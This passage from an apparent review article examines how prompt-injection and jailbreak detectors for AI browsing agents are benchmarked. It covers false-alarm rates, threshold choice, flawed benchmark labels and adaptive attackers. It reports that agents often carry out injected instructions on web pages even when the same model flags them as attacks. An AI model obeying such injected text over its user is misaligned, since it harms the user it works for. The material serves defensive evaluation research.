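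This benchmark is much closer to real attacks than a set of invented ones, but any injection that the first filter or the three models missed never entered it, so measured recall is probably too high. The rewriting may also have left a clue, because only the attacked page in each pair contains original web text surrounded by model-written prose. A detector trained on the pairs could learn to spot the passage whose style doesn't fit, and matching the pages can't prevent this.

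The researchers gave sixteen models a detection prompt and 9,175 test pairs. They presented each page as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format), and as an accessibility tree (the outline screen readers use). GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models, at about 91%, but it flagged 14–15% of the harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5%. On HTML, their scores imply recall of about 97% for GPT-6 Astra and 80% for Opus 5.5. If 1% of pages contained an injection, only about one in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's flags would be correct. Ordinary browsing might produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless pages in this test derive from pages that had looked suspicious.

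The presentation format also affected recall. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. An operator who combined the formats this way would also get the false alarms from all three.

#### Small detectors trained on the pairs

The researchers used 29,500 other pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. For an attacked page *x*<sup>+</sup> and its harmless control *x*<sup>−</sup>, training minimises

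loss = ½ [error on *x*<sup>+</sup> + error on *x*<sup>−</sup>] + λ log(1 + *e*<sup>*m* − *f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) + *f*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)</sup>),

where *f* is the detector's raw score, λ sets the weight of the second term and *m* is 0.5. The first term trains the detector to classify each page alone, as it must in use. The second shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above its control's, and *m* sets the gap it aims for. A topic or layout that both pages share does nothing to widen that gap, so the detector has to find what differs.

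The text detector flagged 1.4% of harmless pages in HTML, 7.4% in Markdown and 5.8% as accessibility trees, using thresholds fixed in advance on pairs from the training data. A stricter threshold, also fixed in advance, lowered the rate to about 1% in every format. At that threshold, the reported F1 implies recall of about 97% in HTML and 83% in the other two formats. Checking 1,000 pages cost about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

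These results are impressive for such small detectors, but the detectors were trained on pairs from the same pipeline as the test data, and the prompted models weren't. Liu's findings suggest that the advantage could shrink on other data. Attacks also change over time. Injections that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of those collected in late 2025 to 35% by the third quarter of 2026. The researchers dated every injection from a live site, so it would be possible to test detectors more strictly by training them on the earlier injections and evaluating them on the later ones.

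### Does recognising an injection mean resisting it?

A model with a high detection score may still follow injections when it acts as an agent. *BrowseSafe++* also had fifteen of the models carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. They followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these, the same model had flagged the same page when asked to classify it.

The gap varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 did so on less than 2%. "Following" included any movement towards the attacker's instruction, even a change of tone, and the agents were told to finish the task without stopping for confirmation. The figures therefore overstate how often an attacker would get what they wanted, but they show that a model can recognise an injection in one setting and act on it in another. This supports using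 a separate monitor, even one that runs on the same model as the agent.

A separate monitor may still prevent little harm. When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 95% of the pages with unmodified injections. The attack success rate fell only from 4.0% to 1.4%, because few of those injections would have worked without the monitor. The share of tasks the agent completed on harmless pages fell from 98% to 91%. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would lose far more tasks than it saved from attack, but the monitor may still be worthwhile if one successful attack would be very damaging.

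### Is the harmless traffic real, and who set the threshold?

The threshold that Sheta and colleagues set using synthetic chats failed badly on real ones, and other detectors have the same problem even when the harmless test data comes from people. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On real chatbot prompts, the detector they examined most closely flagged 12–27%, depending on the model.

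Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but some kinds of attack then got through. On Llama 2, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 11% of them. Their scores were bunched just below the threshold, so letting the false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised recall from 11% to 100%. Recall can therefore depend heavily on a small change in the threshold, and a researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the test results can choose one that makes the detector look better.

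In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) fixed the thresholds of three released injection detectors before testing them, setting each to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the data. The missed attacks had average suspicion scores of 1% or less, so sending only borderline cases to a slower check wouldn't have recovered many of them.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. They tried every threshold on three types of detector, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. They chose difficult prompts, so a normal service would presumably see a lower rate of false alarms.

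The usual remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. Shire and Kim found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections. In the email study, adding NotInject prompts to the training data cut false alarms from 65% to 0.6%. Shire and Kim's finding makes that drop less convincing, because it was measured on other prompts from NotInject.

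### Did the attack arrive, and did the flag come in time?

A test can also go wrong before any monitor runs. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for agents and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent. The software could insert an attack only if its location matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it continued without an error message, and the benchmark still counted the run as an attack. If a monitor were tested on these runs, they would look like missed attacks, although there was nothing to detect.

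The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's task. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate was 21.7% under the original rule and 1.2% when Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool. A monitor trained or tested on labels like these would be penalized for allowing ordinary work.

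Even with correct labels, recall doesn't show whether a detector flagged an injection in time. Pramod and colleagues' timing score measures this. Timing matters less for detectors that screen text before the agent reads it, such as BrowseSafe-Guard.

### Could the attackers adapt?

Tests with fixed attacks overstate protection, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails.

Some of the laboratories' own tests allow repeated attempts, but most of their published results are attack success rates for a whole agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result,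 but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. It also applies only to those scenarios, and the same model did far worse in Anthropic's coding stress test.

Comparing laboratories is even harder. VentureBeat reviewed the laboratories' safety documents from spring 2026 together and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI had published them for one, using known attacks. Meta had used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The organisers of the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gave their full set of attacks to government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can use it for their own tests.

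An attack success rate for a whole agent can't be converted into a monitor's recall or false-positive rate. Anthropic pairs its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with classifiers that look for injections in hidden text, images and deceptive page elements. If attacks on such an agent fail, the classifiers may have caught them or the model may have resisted them. A tester would have to run the same attacks with the classifiers off to separate the two effects, and run harmless pages with the classifiers on to count false alarms.
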